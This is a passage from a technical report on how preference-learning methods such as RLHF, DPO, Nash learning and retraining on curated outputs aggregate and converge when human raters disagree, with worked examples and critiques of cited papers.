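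The regret rule is also biased, towards people with a lot to lose. Suppose two types of people judge two outputs, and each type's favourite is the other's least favourite. The first type values the outputs at 0 and 1, and the second at 0 and 10. With no penalty, a model trained under the regret rule writes the second type's favourite 91% of the time. Under max-min it would do so only 9% of the time, which gives both types the same average reward. If the second type's values were 10 and 20 instead, the model would never write that type's favourite under max-min, but the regret rule's figure would stay at 91%.

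### Keeping the spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, needs no information about raters. Its reward model predicts a range of scores for each output, so a developer can avoid outputs that some people might strongly object to.

In one version, each output has a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $v$, and the model predicts that

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}\right)$$

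where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses means and variances that make the observed votes most probable. The other version divides the scale into fixed scores and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent two separate camps. After training, the developer can rank outputs by a low quantile, such as the score that an output has only a 1% chance of falling below.

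Suppose A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A wins 69% of comparisons, but its 1% quantile is −1.7 and B's is 0.8, so a cautious developer would choose B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier, using the same pairs of replies to jailbreaks.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
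|---|---|---|
| Pooled, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores didn't help on its own. Both new models did worse than the pooled model when replies were ranked by their mean scores, and the improvement came from ranking them more cautiously. The best cautious version ranked the harmful reply higher in about 25 of the 187 test pairs, compared with 47 for the pooled model, but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. These are tests of reward models, so they don't show how often a chatbot trained on the scores would give harmful answers.

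Developers can also use the predicted spread as a sign that the data mix several standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than from the spread within each output. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 89% on helpfulness labels, 77% on harmlessness labels and 53% on a mixture of the two.

With the true spread of values in the opening example, the 1% quantile is 0 for the long and short answers and 3 for the medium one. Ranking by that quantile gives the same result as max-min, and it would protect any group larger than 1% of raters. It would also penalise a joke that 2% of people hate as if it were dangerous, because the score doesn't reflect why people object.

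The method can't always detect the spread, though. If A and B tie, the formula gives them equal means, but any variances fit equally well. The model can learn about the spread only from comparisons with other outputs, and two groups with exactly opposite tastes can produce ties in every comparison.

### Giving each group its share

Proportional rules give a minority's preferred answers a share of the model's outputs, even when most people would vote against them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two outputs that divide raters 51 to 49. A model trained with Nash learning or by fully optimising a pooled reward always produces the first output, but would always produce the second if two percent of the raters changed sides. A proportional policy would produce the first output 51% of the time before that shift and 49% of the time after it.

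Exact proportionality requires knowing how many people like each output best, and pairwise win rates can't always reveal that. They do set a ceiling. Assuming that raters always vote for the output they rank higher, anyone whose favourite is $y$ votes for it against every rival. The share of people who like $y$ best therefore can't exceed its lowest win rate, $c(y)$. Kim and colleagues calculate this ceiling for every output and set

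$$\pi(y)=\frac{c(y)}{\sum_{y'}c(y')}$$

In the opening example, the ceilings are 70% for the long answer and 30% for each of the others. The policy writes the long answer 54% of the time and the medium and short answers 23% each. The medium answer gets a share because the win rates don't rule out that 30% of people like it best. Each type's favourite still gets 77% of its proportional share. With only two outputs, the policy is exactly proportional.

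Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. For each film, they divided the share of the policy's recommendations that went to it by the share of people who like it best. The lowest of these ratios is the policy's proportionality score, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 77.8% | 0 |
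| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The proportional rule's win rate is so much lower because it recommends films that most people wouldn't choose. No rule can always choose a majority winner and also guarantee every group a share, but a developer can move between these two goals by multiplying each ceiling by $e^{\kappa c(y)}$ before dividing. As $\kappa$ grows, the policy concentrates on the output with the highest ceiling, which is the majority winner if there is one.

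The results were less clear with language models. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on simulated people's favourite colours, the proportionality score was 0.09, against 0.00 for DPO, and the win rate against the untrained model fell from 86% to 62%. On ordinary prompts with two simulated groups who wanted different levels of expertise, the scores were 0.14 and 0.13. GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited, and the researchers think its errors hid some of the effect.

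Researchers also disagree about what a trained model is for. Kim and colleagues want the policy to reflect the population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* treats the policy as a tool for making decisions and argues that nobody should use it to represent people's collective preferences, even when the aggregation is done well. On that view, a medical assistant should give the answer that helps people most, and a survey is a better way to find out what people think.

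### Raters who try to game the rule

The rules differ in how much raters can gain by voting dishonestly. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a group with share $s$ can never push its favourite's probability above $(1+s)/2$, and the limit is often much lower. In the opening example, type 2 could raise the short answer's probability from 23% to at most 30% by pretending to dislike the medium answer most. But the medium answer would then disappear, and type 2's average reward would fall from 1.85 to 1.5. In the film experiment, a group that manipulated its votes raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under the pooled reward, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional rule with $\kappa=1$.

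Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, try to remove the incentive to lie altogether. They estimate a reward function for each rater. All raters share one learned set of features but have their own weights, so the estimates for people with few votes also draw on everyone else's data. If there are too few votes even for that, the method fits one reward function per cluster of similar raters. It then combines the rewards using a rule from a family that satisfies six axioms from social choice theory, and trains the policy on the result. Who benefits depends on which rule the developer picks.

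In another version, raters state how often they would like the model to give each of several answers. The algorithm combines these percentages directly, without assuming anything about how raters' rewards determine them. Park and colleagues prove that if the percentages follow the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options, combining them is equivalent to combining the rewards.

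One way to keep raters honest, borrowed from auction theory, is to attach a cost to each report. Without that cost, a rater can gain by exaggerating. In a simplified example, three raters say how often the model should write A, and the model uses the mean. Two want 30% and the third wants 60%, so honest answers give 40%. If the third rater claims to want 100%, the mean rises to about 53%, much closer to the 60% they actually want.

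Now suppose each rater's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the result and what they want, and that the third rater must pay for the dissatisfaction they cause the other two.

| Third rater's report | Result | Own dissatisfaction | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 40% | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 100% (exaggerated) | 53% | 44 | 1,089 | 1,133 |

The third rater now loses less by reporting honestly, because the rater's total loss equals the combined dissatisfaction of all three people, which is smallest when the result is the mean of their honest wishes.

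A company could build such charges into contractors' pay if it knew how much they cared about the model's behaviour compared with money. Unpaid users of a public chatbot would probably just stop giving feedback. The charges also generally don't stop raters from coordinating their answers.

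## Does fitting and optimising still converge when the feedback conflicts?

Each rule for combining feedback defines a best policy, but training still has to reach it. With the ordinary pooled loss, conflicting votes make this easier, because they stop the fitted scores from growing without limit. Disagreement causes more trouble for methods that sort raters into types and for methods that train a model to beat earlier versions of itself.

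### Why split votes help the fit

If every output has its own score, the pooled loss is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. But the loss may have no minimum. When all raters pick A over B, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, widens the gap to 4.6 after 100 steps of size 1, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. If only 73% of raters pick A, the best gap is about 0.99, and gradient descent comes within 0.0001 of it in 50 steps.

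With more than two outputs, the scores can diverge even if every output wins sometimes. Suppose raters split over A and B, and over C and D, but always prefer either of the first two to either of the last two. Every output wins some comparisons, but the fit pushes the two pairs' scores infinitely far apart. Ford found the exact condition for finite scores in 1957. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* states it in terms of sports teams. Finite scores exist unless the teams can be divided into two groups, one of which won every game against the other. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) give an equivalent condition in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. If each win is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, there must be a path along the arrows from any output to any other. The fit is then unique, apart from a constant added to all the scores.

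Disagreement helps to meet this condition. According to *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), a unique fit exists whenever the pairs with split votes link all the outputs. Ten votes on a pair have a 96% chance of including at least one for each side if raters divide 73–27, but a 10% chance if they divide 99–1.

Developers usually collect one label per pair, but if a prompt has only two outputs and one label, separate scores for them have no finite best fit. DPO has the same problem because its loss keeps falling as the losing output's probability approaches zero, whatever the penalty weight $\lambda$. Real models avoid infinite scores partly because all outputs share the network's parameters, and partly because developers stop training early or penalise large scores. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection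 condition fails* (2014) proposes transforming the win counts so that a unique fit always exists.

Evenly split votes also give a more precise estimate of the gap than lopsided ones. With 100 votes from different raters, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 if the votes split evenly and about 1 if they split 99–1.

Estimating the difference between two outputs' scores takes more votes when nobody compares them directly. Han and colleagues treat each comparison as a one-ohm resistor in a circuit. A hundred direct comparisons between two outputs give a resistance of 0.01 ohms, while a chain of four links with a hundred comparisons each gives 0.04 ohms. The main part of their error bound grows with the square root of the resistance, so it is twice as large for the chain. Their theorem assumes that a single set of scores produced all the votes. When raters conflict, the estimates for a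 fixed set of outputs still converge to the pooled fit, but this error bound no longer applies.

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee against false bottoms disappears, even if all the raters agree.

### How many votes does a separate reward need?

Fitting a reward for each rater takes far more data. Park and colleagues, whose method gives raters shared features and personal weights, prove an upper limit on how much reward a rater loses through estimation errors. If $N$ raters make $m$ comparisons each, and each has $k$ weights, the limit is roughly

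$$C\sqrt{\frac{k\,G}{Nm}+\frac{k+\log N}{m}}$$

Here $C$ measures how well the comparisons cover the outputs a good policy would produce, and $G$ measures the size of the family of reward functions the method searches. The omitted constants grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. The formula therefore shows how errors shrink, but a developer could not use it to decide how many votes to collect.

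The second term is the loss from having to learn each rater's own weights, and recruiting more raters doesn't reduce it. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons per rater, for example 200 instead of 50. Park and colleagues also prove that in the hardest cases every method loses at least an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{k/m}$, however many raters there are.

Having more raters does help the method estimate the shared features. Suppose it compresses LLaMA 7B's list of 4,096 numbers into ten features. For 1,000 raters, it has to estimate about 51,000 numbers, compared with 4.1 million if each rater had a separate weight for every entry in the list. Each new rater adds ten more weights to estimate, so adding raters shrinks only the part of the first term that comes from the features.

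Park and colleagues' proof also requires raters to differ enough that their weights spread across all $k$ directions. If everyone had the same weights, their votes would reveal only one combination of the features. Once the method has learned the features, a new rater only needs to supply enough comparisons to determine their own $k$ weights.

Grouping raters into clusters reduces the number of rewards to estimate, but the guarantee is weaker. One part of the error falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many comparisons. Another part comes from grouping raters with different preferences, and more comparisons don't remove it. Using more clusters reduces this second part but leaves fewer comparisons for estimating each cluster's reward.

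### Why sorting raters can stop in the wrong place

The guarantee for clusters covers only the best possible grouping of raters, which is hard to find. In practice, Park and colleagues alternate between assigning raters to clusters and refitting the rewards, as earlier clustering methods do. Neither step makes the fit worse, so the fit converges, but it may do so on a poor grouping.

Suppose raters care about length and formality. Half prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, and both groups pick the length they prefer 90% of the time. Separately, half prefer more formal answers and half prefer less formal ones, and both groups pick the style they prefer 70% of the time. All four combinations of preferences are equally common, every rater votes many times, and the developer fits two rewards.

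Sorting raters by whether they prefer long or short answers gives the better fit, because length is what they feel strongly about. But suppose the algorithm starts with one reward that favours formal answers and one that favours informal ones. Each reward is then assigned equal numbers of raters who like long answers and raters who like short ones, so refitting removes any effect of length from both. The rewards still differ only on formality, so the next assignment step doesn't move any raters. The algorithm has converged, but when two answers differ only in length, both rewards predict a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the longer one, even though every rater has a strong preference.

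| Sorted by | Average loss on a length vote | Average loss on a formality vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| Formality | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.30 |

Changing the rewards slightly doesn't move the algorithm away from the worse solution, because a small difference between them on length doesn't outweigh their difference on formality. Developers can run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result, though this doesn't guarantee the best grouping. If both rewards start identical, the algorithm stays at the pooled fit and never separates the raters.

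### Training on one group at a time

Disagreement adds noise when an optimiser uses only a few votes at a time. At the best fit for a 73–27 split, each vote for A pushes the gap up a little and each vote for B pushes it down by more, but the pushes cancel on average. With one vote per step and a step size of 0.02, the gap wanders about 0.1 either side of its limit. Other splits give about the same figure unless they are close to unanimous, because the loss curves more sharply when the votes are noisier. Shrinking the steps over time lets the gap settle.

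The pushes don't cancel in the same way if each group trains separately for a while. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) studies this arrangement, which might suit hospitals that can't share their patients' data. In each round, a server sends every group the current model. Each group takes $E$ DPO steps on its own comparisons, and the server averages the results.

The analysis measures conflict by $\kappa^2$, the average squared distance between a group's gradient and the mean gradient. Dividing the earlier population, in which 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 5, into ten equal groups, each containing one type of rater, gives a $\kappa^2$ of 0.18 however long training lasts. At the pooled fit, the first type's votes still push towards A, and the second type's votes push towards B with equal total force.

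If all $N$ groups take part in each of $R$ rounds, Jiang's bound is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=0}^{R-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_r)\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2(L_0-L^*)}{\eta ER}+\frac{2M\eta\zeta^2}{N}+8M^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the pooled loss, which is zero where training stops. On the right, $L_0$ is the starting loss, $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, $\eta$ is the step size, $M$ limits how quickly gradients change, and $\zeta^2$ is the noise in each group's own gradients. The $\kappa^2$ term grows with the number of local steps. But if the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$, the right side goes to zero as $R$ grows, so conflict slows training but doesn't prevent convergence.

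The theorem assumes a policy built from a weighted sum of fixed features, which a transformer is not. It also assumes that $\kappa$ and the noise stay within fixed bounds for all parameter values, and that $\eta$ is at most $1/(8ME)$.

Jiang also states a lower bound, under which no algorithm can in general get the error below the order of $E\kappa^2/S$, where $S$ is the number of groups that take part in each round. This contradicts the upper bound, which goes to zero with full participation and shrinking steps while the lower bound does not change. The lower bound can't be right as stated, because it gets worse as an algorithm is allowed more local steps, and an algorithm allowed six steps can take just one. It also fails on the example in its own proof, where half the groups want a parameter at $\alpha$, half want it at $-\alpha$, and each group's loss is half the squared distance from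 the value it wants. When every group takes part, averaging their results moves the parameter straight towards the midpoint, where the pooled loss is lowest.

The proof of the upper bound also has a gap. Jiang first derives a limit that includes a fixed term of $2\kappa^2$, which no step size can remove, and then replaces that term with ones that vanish as the steps shrink. The replacement is invalid for small steps, but the conclusion is still probably closer to the truth than the limit with the fixed term. With one local step per round and equal amounts of data, averaging the groups' results is the same as taking an ordinary step on the pooled loss, so $\kappa$ makes no difference.

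### What the groups get when training stops

The gradient of the pooled loss can reach zero at a model that no group would have chosen. In the 60/40 population, the pooled gap settles at 0.12, while the two types want gaps of 2 and −5.

Long local runs can change where training settles. Suppose each group trains to its own best fit before the server averages the results. If the groups return gaps of 2 and −5, the average weighted by size is −0.8, which is the average reward gap. The model now favours B, as average utility does but the pooled loss does not. The drift that counts as an error in the bound has therefore brought the model closer to what raters value on average. However, this arithmetic applies to a single pair with its own gap, and Jiang's restriction on step size rules out such long local runs.

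Jiang tested the method on DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. Five groups held 120 comparisons each, from either Reddit votes or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows how much gradient remained after 80 rounds.

| Local steps per round | Reddit votes | Anthropic data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

More local steps helped, although the $\kappa^2$ term alone would predict the opposite. The step size was 0.0001, which made that term negligible, and the runs with six local steps did six times as much training. The experiment also didn't vary how much the groups disagreed, so it can't show how conflict affects convergence.

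Pooling all the data in one place gave the slowest convergence in these tests, which Jiang attributes to smaller batches. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) later found the reverse in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, where they trained a tiny GPT-2 on 120 comparisons in total. Centralised training brought the DPO loss down to 0.42, while training in separate groups got stuck at about 0.7 when nothing kept their reference policies the same. An untrained model has a loss of 0.69, so those runs had learned almost nothing.

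Resetting every group's reference policy to the current shared model every four rounds reduced the loss to 0.62. But resets also change the policy that training converges to. If raters split 73–27 in favour of A and training finishes between resets, the policy's odds of writing A grow by another factor of $(73/27)^{1/\lambda}$ after each reset, until it writes only A. Jiang and colleagues describe convergence bounds for training with conflicting groups and periodic resets as "entirely open". They also warn that when groups want opposite things, averaging can produce a model that "satisfies no client well".

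### Preferences that go round in a circle

Pooled training still converges on the earlier cycle, in which three equal groups rank three outputs A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The only best fit gives all three outputs the same reward, so the trained policy stays at the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the trained policy will too. When raters value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, the first group then gets 1.7 on average and the second gets 0.3.

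Nash learning uses the win rates directly, so a cycle doesn't leave it with a flat reward. Its equilibrium here is to produce each of the three outputs a third of the time, but that equilibrium is difficult to reach.

One approach is to train each new version of the model to beat the last one. If the model writes A, two-thirds of raters prefer C, so the next version writes C. The version after that writes B, then A again, and so on forever. A gentler kind of self-play raises the probability of outputs that do well against the current model:

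$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,w_t(y)}$$

where $w_t(y)$ is the output's win rate against the current policy. With very small steps, this update keeps the product of the three probabilities constant, so the model can never reach the equilibrium, where the product is largest. If it starts at 50% A and 25% each for the others, every output's share swings between 19% and 50%. With larger steps the swings widen.

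The average of all the versions approaches a third for each output, but using it would mean storing every version. Circling also doesn't lower raters' average utility in this example, because all three outputs have an average utility of 1. However, the group the model serves best changes from version to version.

### When Nash learning settles

The penalty for leaving the reference policy can stop the circling. If the reference policy writes all three outputs equally often, the model spirals in to the equilibrium. If the reference policy is uneven, the model settles away from it. With the 80–10–10 reference policy and $\lambda=0.1$, the model settles at 63% A, 7% B and 30% C, and a rival that always writes C would beat it 59% of the time.

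*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the guarantees for several algorithms. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues' original paper on Nash learning, shrinks its error by a constant factor per step, but it converges towards the penalised solution. The table covers methods that approach the unpenalised equilibrium, including MPO (magnetic preference optimisation; Wang and colleagues, 2024) and EGPO (Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The error is how far the best rival's win rate exceeds 50%.

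| Method | What gets close to equilibrium | Steps needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | the average of all versions | about 100 times as many |
| MPO | the latest version | about 100 times as many |
| EGPO | the latest version | about 10 times as many |
| Optimistic updates | the latest version | a fixed number more |

The last row is Chen and colleagues' result for an algorithm that game theorists already used. In each round, the model first makes a trial move based on the previous round's win rates. It then goes back and makes the real move, using win rates against the trial version. The real move therefore accounts for where self-play is heading, which damps the circling. When they ran the algorithm on a three-way cycle, starting from a model that gave the same output almost every time, the model oscillated at first and then converged steadily.

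The guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every output some probability. The three-way cycle has one, but a language model can also write gibberish, and no equilibrium includes an output that loses to nearly everything. An earlier result by Wei and colleagues covers games with a single equilibrium, such as those where one output beats all the rest, but it allows an exponentially long wait before steady progress begins. Chen and colleagues' bound on the wait includes a factor of $1/\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium the algorithm approaches. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, this factor alone is $10^{18}$. They also cite a proof that algorithms of this type can be arbitrarily slow even with two options.

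These guarantees all assume that the algorithm knows the win rates. If it has to learn them from raters during training, it gets little information about outputs that the current model rarely writes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting inefficiency can grow exponentially with $1/\lambda$ for the standard iterative method. The paper's method removes this exponential growth by deliberately exploring outputs that might beat the current model's.

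## Does repeated retraining on outputs people choose converge when raters differ?

Repeated retraining converges even when raters differ, as long as each round includes enough reference data. Without reference data, some patterns of disagreement keep the model changing forever. Even if the model settles, it can end up favouring divisive outputs over ones that people like more on average.

### Training on the picks

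*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with Midjourney, an image generator. A user types a prompt such as "butterfly going to the bathroom", Midjourney generates four images, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains only the enlarged images, so anyone who trains a new model on it is training on users' choices.

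In each round, the current model $p_t$ produces a pool of $K$ outputs and a person picks one. The next model, $p_{t+1}$, then learns to imitate the picks. This training needs no reward model and no record of the outputs that lost. A person picks each output with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, which for a pool of two is the Bradley-Terry model. If the next model imitates the picks perfectly, then

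$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_t(x),\qquad H_t(x)=K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j<K}e^{\,r(x_j)-r(x)}}\right]$$

where the average is over the other $K-1$ outputs in the pool. The factor $H_t(x)$ is how much the picking multiplies an output's share. It can't exceed $K$. For pools of two, it is twice the output's win rate against the current model, counting a pair of identical outputs as half a win.

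Say output A scores 1 point more than output B, and the model initially writes each half the time. A quarter of the pools contain only A, a quarter only B, and half contain both. People pick A from 73% of the mixed pools, so A's share rises to 62%. After five rounds, it is 93%.

Larger pools speed this up, because people have more good options to choose from. With an unlimited pool, $H_t(x)$ becomes $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average over the model's outputs, and A's odds grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every round. After $t$ rounds, the model is exactly the policy RLHF would produce from the starting model with a penalty weight of $\lambda=1/t$. Ten rounds correspond to $\lambda=0.1$, the setting that turned modest majorities into near-certainty in earlier examples.

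### When everyone shares one reward

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone chooses according to the same reward function. They prove that when the model is retrained without reference data, the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises every round, and rises faster when the model's outputs vary more in quality. The model converges to producing only the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model could write, in their original proportions. For example, if two outputs tie for the highest score and start with shares of 6% and 2%, they end with 75% and 25%.

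One test of this used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. A simulated user preferred pictures that a classifier recognised as planes, and within ten rounds of retraining the generator produced almost nothing else. In another test, the simulated user preferred pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever they showed. The generator's output still became more and more unevenly divided among the classes, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

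Developers can counteract this with reference mixing, where a share $\alpha$ of each round's training data comes from a fixed source such as real pictures or the original model. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the data in the second test, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing still raises the average of $e^{r(x)}$ above its starting value. They also prove that, with enough reference data, the model stays within a fixed distance of that data, but they don't prove that the model converges.

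### Adding noise to the choice

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to people who disagree. Each output in the pool gets a score of $r(x)+\varepsilon(x)$, where $\varepsilon(x)$ is random, and a person picks by the same rule as before, using these scores.

They intend the noise to cover both inconsistency in each rater's choices and stable differences in taste between raters. But they draw it separately for every output in the pool, even for two copies of the same text, so the model leaves out raters whose tastes are consistent across the pool.

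The results depend on the noise-averaged utility,

$$Q(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}\big]=e^{r(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\varepsilon(x)}\big]$$

Suppose an output has a reward of 0, and the noise is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. Its average score is still 0, but its $Q$ is $(2.72+0.37)/2=1.54$. An output with the same reward and no noise has a $Q$ of 1.

With reference mixing, the update is

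$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $H_t$ now also averages over the noise. For an unlimited pool, $H_t(x)$ is $Q(x)$ divided by the average $Q$ of the current model's outputs. Nobody can look through an unlimited pool, but the case approximates very large ones and gives simpler formulas.

Zhao and colleagues prove convergence in four cases. In two, they assume the noise has the same distribution for every output. In the other two, the distribution can differ between outputs.

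| Case | Noise in the theorem | Where the model settles | Sense of convergence | Effect of a small reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite pool, no reference data | same for every output | the starting model's outputs with the highest $Q$ | KL divergence | can replace the limit completely |
| Unlimited pool, no reference data | any | the starting model's outputs with the highest $Q$ | KL divergence | can replace the limit completely |
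| Finite pool, $\alpha$ above $(K-1)/K$ | same for every output | one limit, with no known formula | total variation distance | small, with an explicit bound |
| Unlimited pool with reference data | any | one limit, with a formula | Hilbert projective metric | shrinks to nothing with the error |

In the first two cases, the KL divergence depends only on how often the model writes one of the winning outputs. If it does so 99% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. If the distance is 0.02 and one model writes poems 10% of the time, the other writes them between 8% and 12% of the time. The Hilbert projective metric is stricter because it compares the ratio of the two models' probabilities across all outputs. For a model to converge in this metric, the ratio of each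 output's probability to its limiting value must approach 1, even for an output that the limiting model writes once in a million times.

The formula for the last case is

$$p^*(x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,Q(x)/c}$$

where $c$ is the average of $Q$ under $p^*$ itself. Outputs with a higher $Q$ get a larger multiple of their reference share. If the reference data contain some of the highest-$Q$ outputs, any positive $\alpha$ is enough for convergence. Otherwise $\alpha$ has to exceed a minimum that depends on how close the reference outputs come to the highest $Q$. The theorem also requires that $Q$ doesn't get arbitrarily close to zero and that the starting model isn't too different from the reference data.

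### How much reference data does a finite pool need?

For a finite pool of size $K$, the theorem requires reference data to make up more than $(K-1)/K$ of the training data. That is more than half for pools of two, more than three-quarters for pools of four and more than 90% for pools of ten.

This follows from comparing two versions of the model whose total variation distance is $d$. We can generate an output from each so that the two outputs are identical with probability $1-d$. If we fill two pools of $K$ outputs this way, the chance that the pools differ is at most $Kd$. When the pools are identical, people's picks from them have the same distribution, so the distributions of picks from the two models are at most $Kd$ apart. Only a share $1-\alpha$ of the next round's data consists of picks, which lowers the bound to $\rho d$, with $\rho=K(1-\alpha)$.

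If $\rho$ is below 1, every round brings the two versions closer together. The model therefore converges to the same limit wherever it starts. With $K=2$ and $\alpha=0.75$, $\rho$ is 0.5, so the distance to the limit at least halves each round. After ten rounds, the distance is less than a thousandth of its initial value.

However, a loop with this much reference data can't change the model much. Picking from a pool of two can at most double an output's share. With $\alpha=0.75$, each output's share at the limit is therefore at most 0.75 times its reference share plus 0.25 times twice its own share, so it is at most 1.5 times its reference share. In the example where A scores 1 point more than B, a model with evenly split reference data settles at 54% A. Even if everybody always picked A and reference data made up barely more than half of the total, A would reach only about 71%.

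The threshold is probably much higher than necessary. With two possible outputs and pools of two, the loop converges for any positive $\alpha$, as long as both outputs appear in the reference data. The more often the current model writes A, the more often the next one does, so A's share moves in one direction until it settles. With only 10% reference data, again evenly split, A settles at 89%.

It's also odd, as Zhao and colleagues point out, that larger finite pools require more reference data when an unlimited pool may need hardly any. The argument above counts every difference between two pools as if it completely changed the pick, but in a pool of 1,000 one different output rarely matters.

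### What a small reward error can do

Suppose people value A at 1.00 and B at 0.99, and a bias in how they see the outputs lowers A's reward by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.01. Without reference data, the model eventually produces only A if the loop is unbiased and only B if it is biased. The total variation distance between the two limits is 1, the largest possible.

This happens because the limit depends only on which output is ahead. Every round multiplies the leader's odds again, so a lead of 0.01 eventually has the same effect as a lead of 10, but it takes much longer. From an even start with an unlimited pool, A's share after ten rounds is 52.5% without the bias and 47.5% with it. The leader's odds would take about 460 rounds to reach 100 to 1.

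Zhao and colleagues describe the loop as unstable under "arbitrarily small" errors, but this holds only if some outputs score arbitrarily close to the best one. If the best output leads every other by a full point, an error of 0.01 doesn't change the limit. However, language models can write huge numbers of nearly equivalent texts, so outputs that score almost as high as the best one are probably common.

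With reference data above the threshold, the effect of an error stays bounded. Say the error changes each output's reward by at most $\eta$. This shifts the next model by at most $\rho\eta/4$ in total variation distance. Each later round can add the same amount again but shrinks the existing shift by a factor of $\rho$, so the total is at most

$$\frac{\rho\eta}{4}\,(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots)=\frac{\eta\rho}{4(1-\rho)}$$

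With $K=2$ and $\alpha=0.75$, the bound is $\eta/4$, so an error of 0.1 can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many rounds follow. If the reference share falls to 55%, the bound rises to $2.25\eta$, or 22.5 points for the same error. For the error of 0.01 above, the $\eta/4$ bound is 0.25 points, and the actual shift with evenly split reference data is about 0.08 points.

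### Do the guarantees survive disagreement?

Zhao and colleagues write that their convergence and stability guarantees "survive under heterogeneous human preferences". Under the same-noise assumption, this is true but not very informative. If the noise has the same distribution for every output, it multiplies every $Q$ by the same number, so the output with the highest reward also has the highest $Q$. Without reference data, the model then converges to the same point as it would if all raters agreed. The assumption also means that no output is more controversial than any other, but people disagree more about an answer on abortion than about one on the boiling point of water.

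If the noise can differ between outputs, retraining with an unlimited pool is still guaranteed to converge, but to a different target. Suppose A and B have the same average reward. Everyone feels the same about B, but A's reward has Gaussian noise with variance 2, so some people love it and others hate it. For Gaussian noise with variance $v$, the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ is $e^{v/2}$, so A's $Q$ is $e$ times B's, and A's odds multiply by $e$ each round. From an even start, they reach about 148 to 1 after five rounds, even though people like the two outputs equally on average.

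The divisive output wins because the exponential weights enthusiasm much more heavily than dislike. A rater who loves A picks it over everything else in the pool, while a rater who hates A can only decline to pick it, which lowers its chances no more than if they had found it slightly dull.

Reference data reduce this effect but don't remove it. If half of each round's data come from an evenly split reference source, A's share settles at 67%.

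The size of the pool makes a big difference here:

| Pool size | A's share after five rounds without reference data |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| Unlimited | 99.3% |

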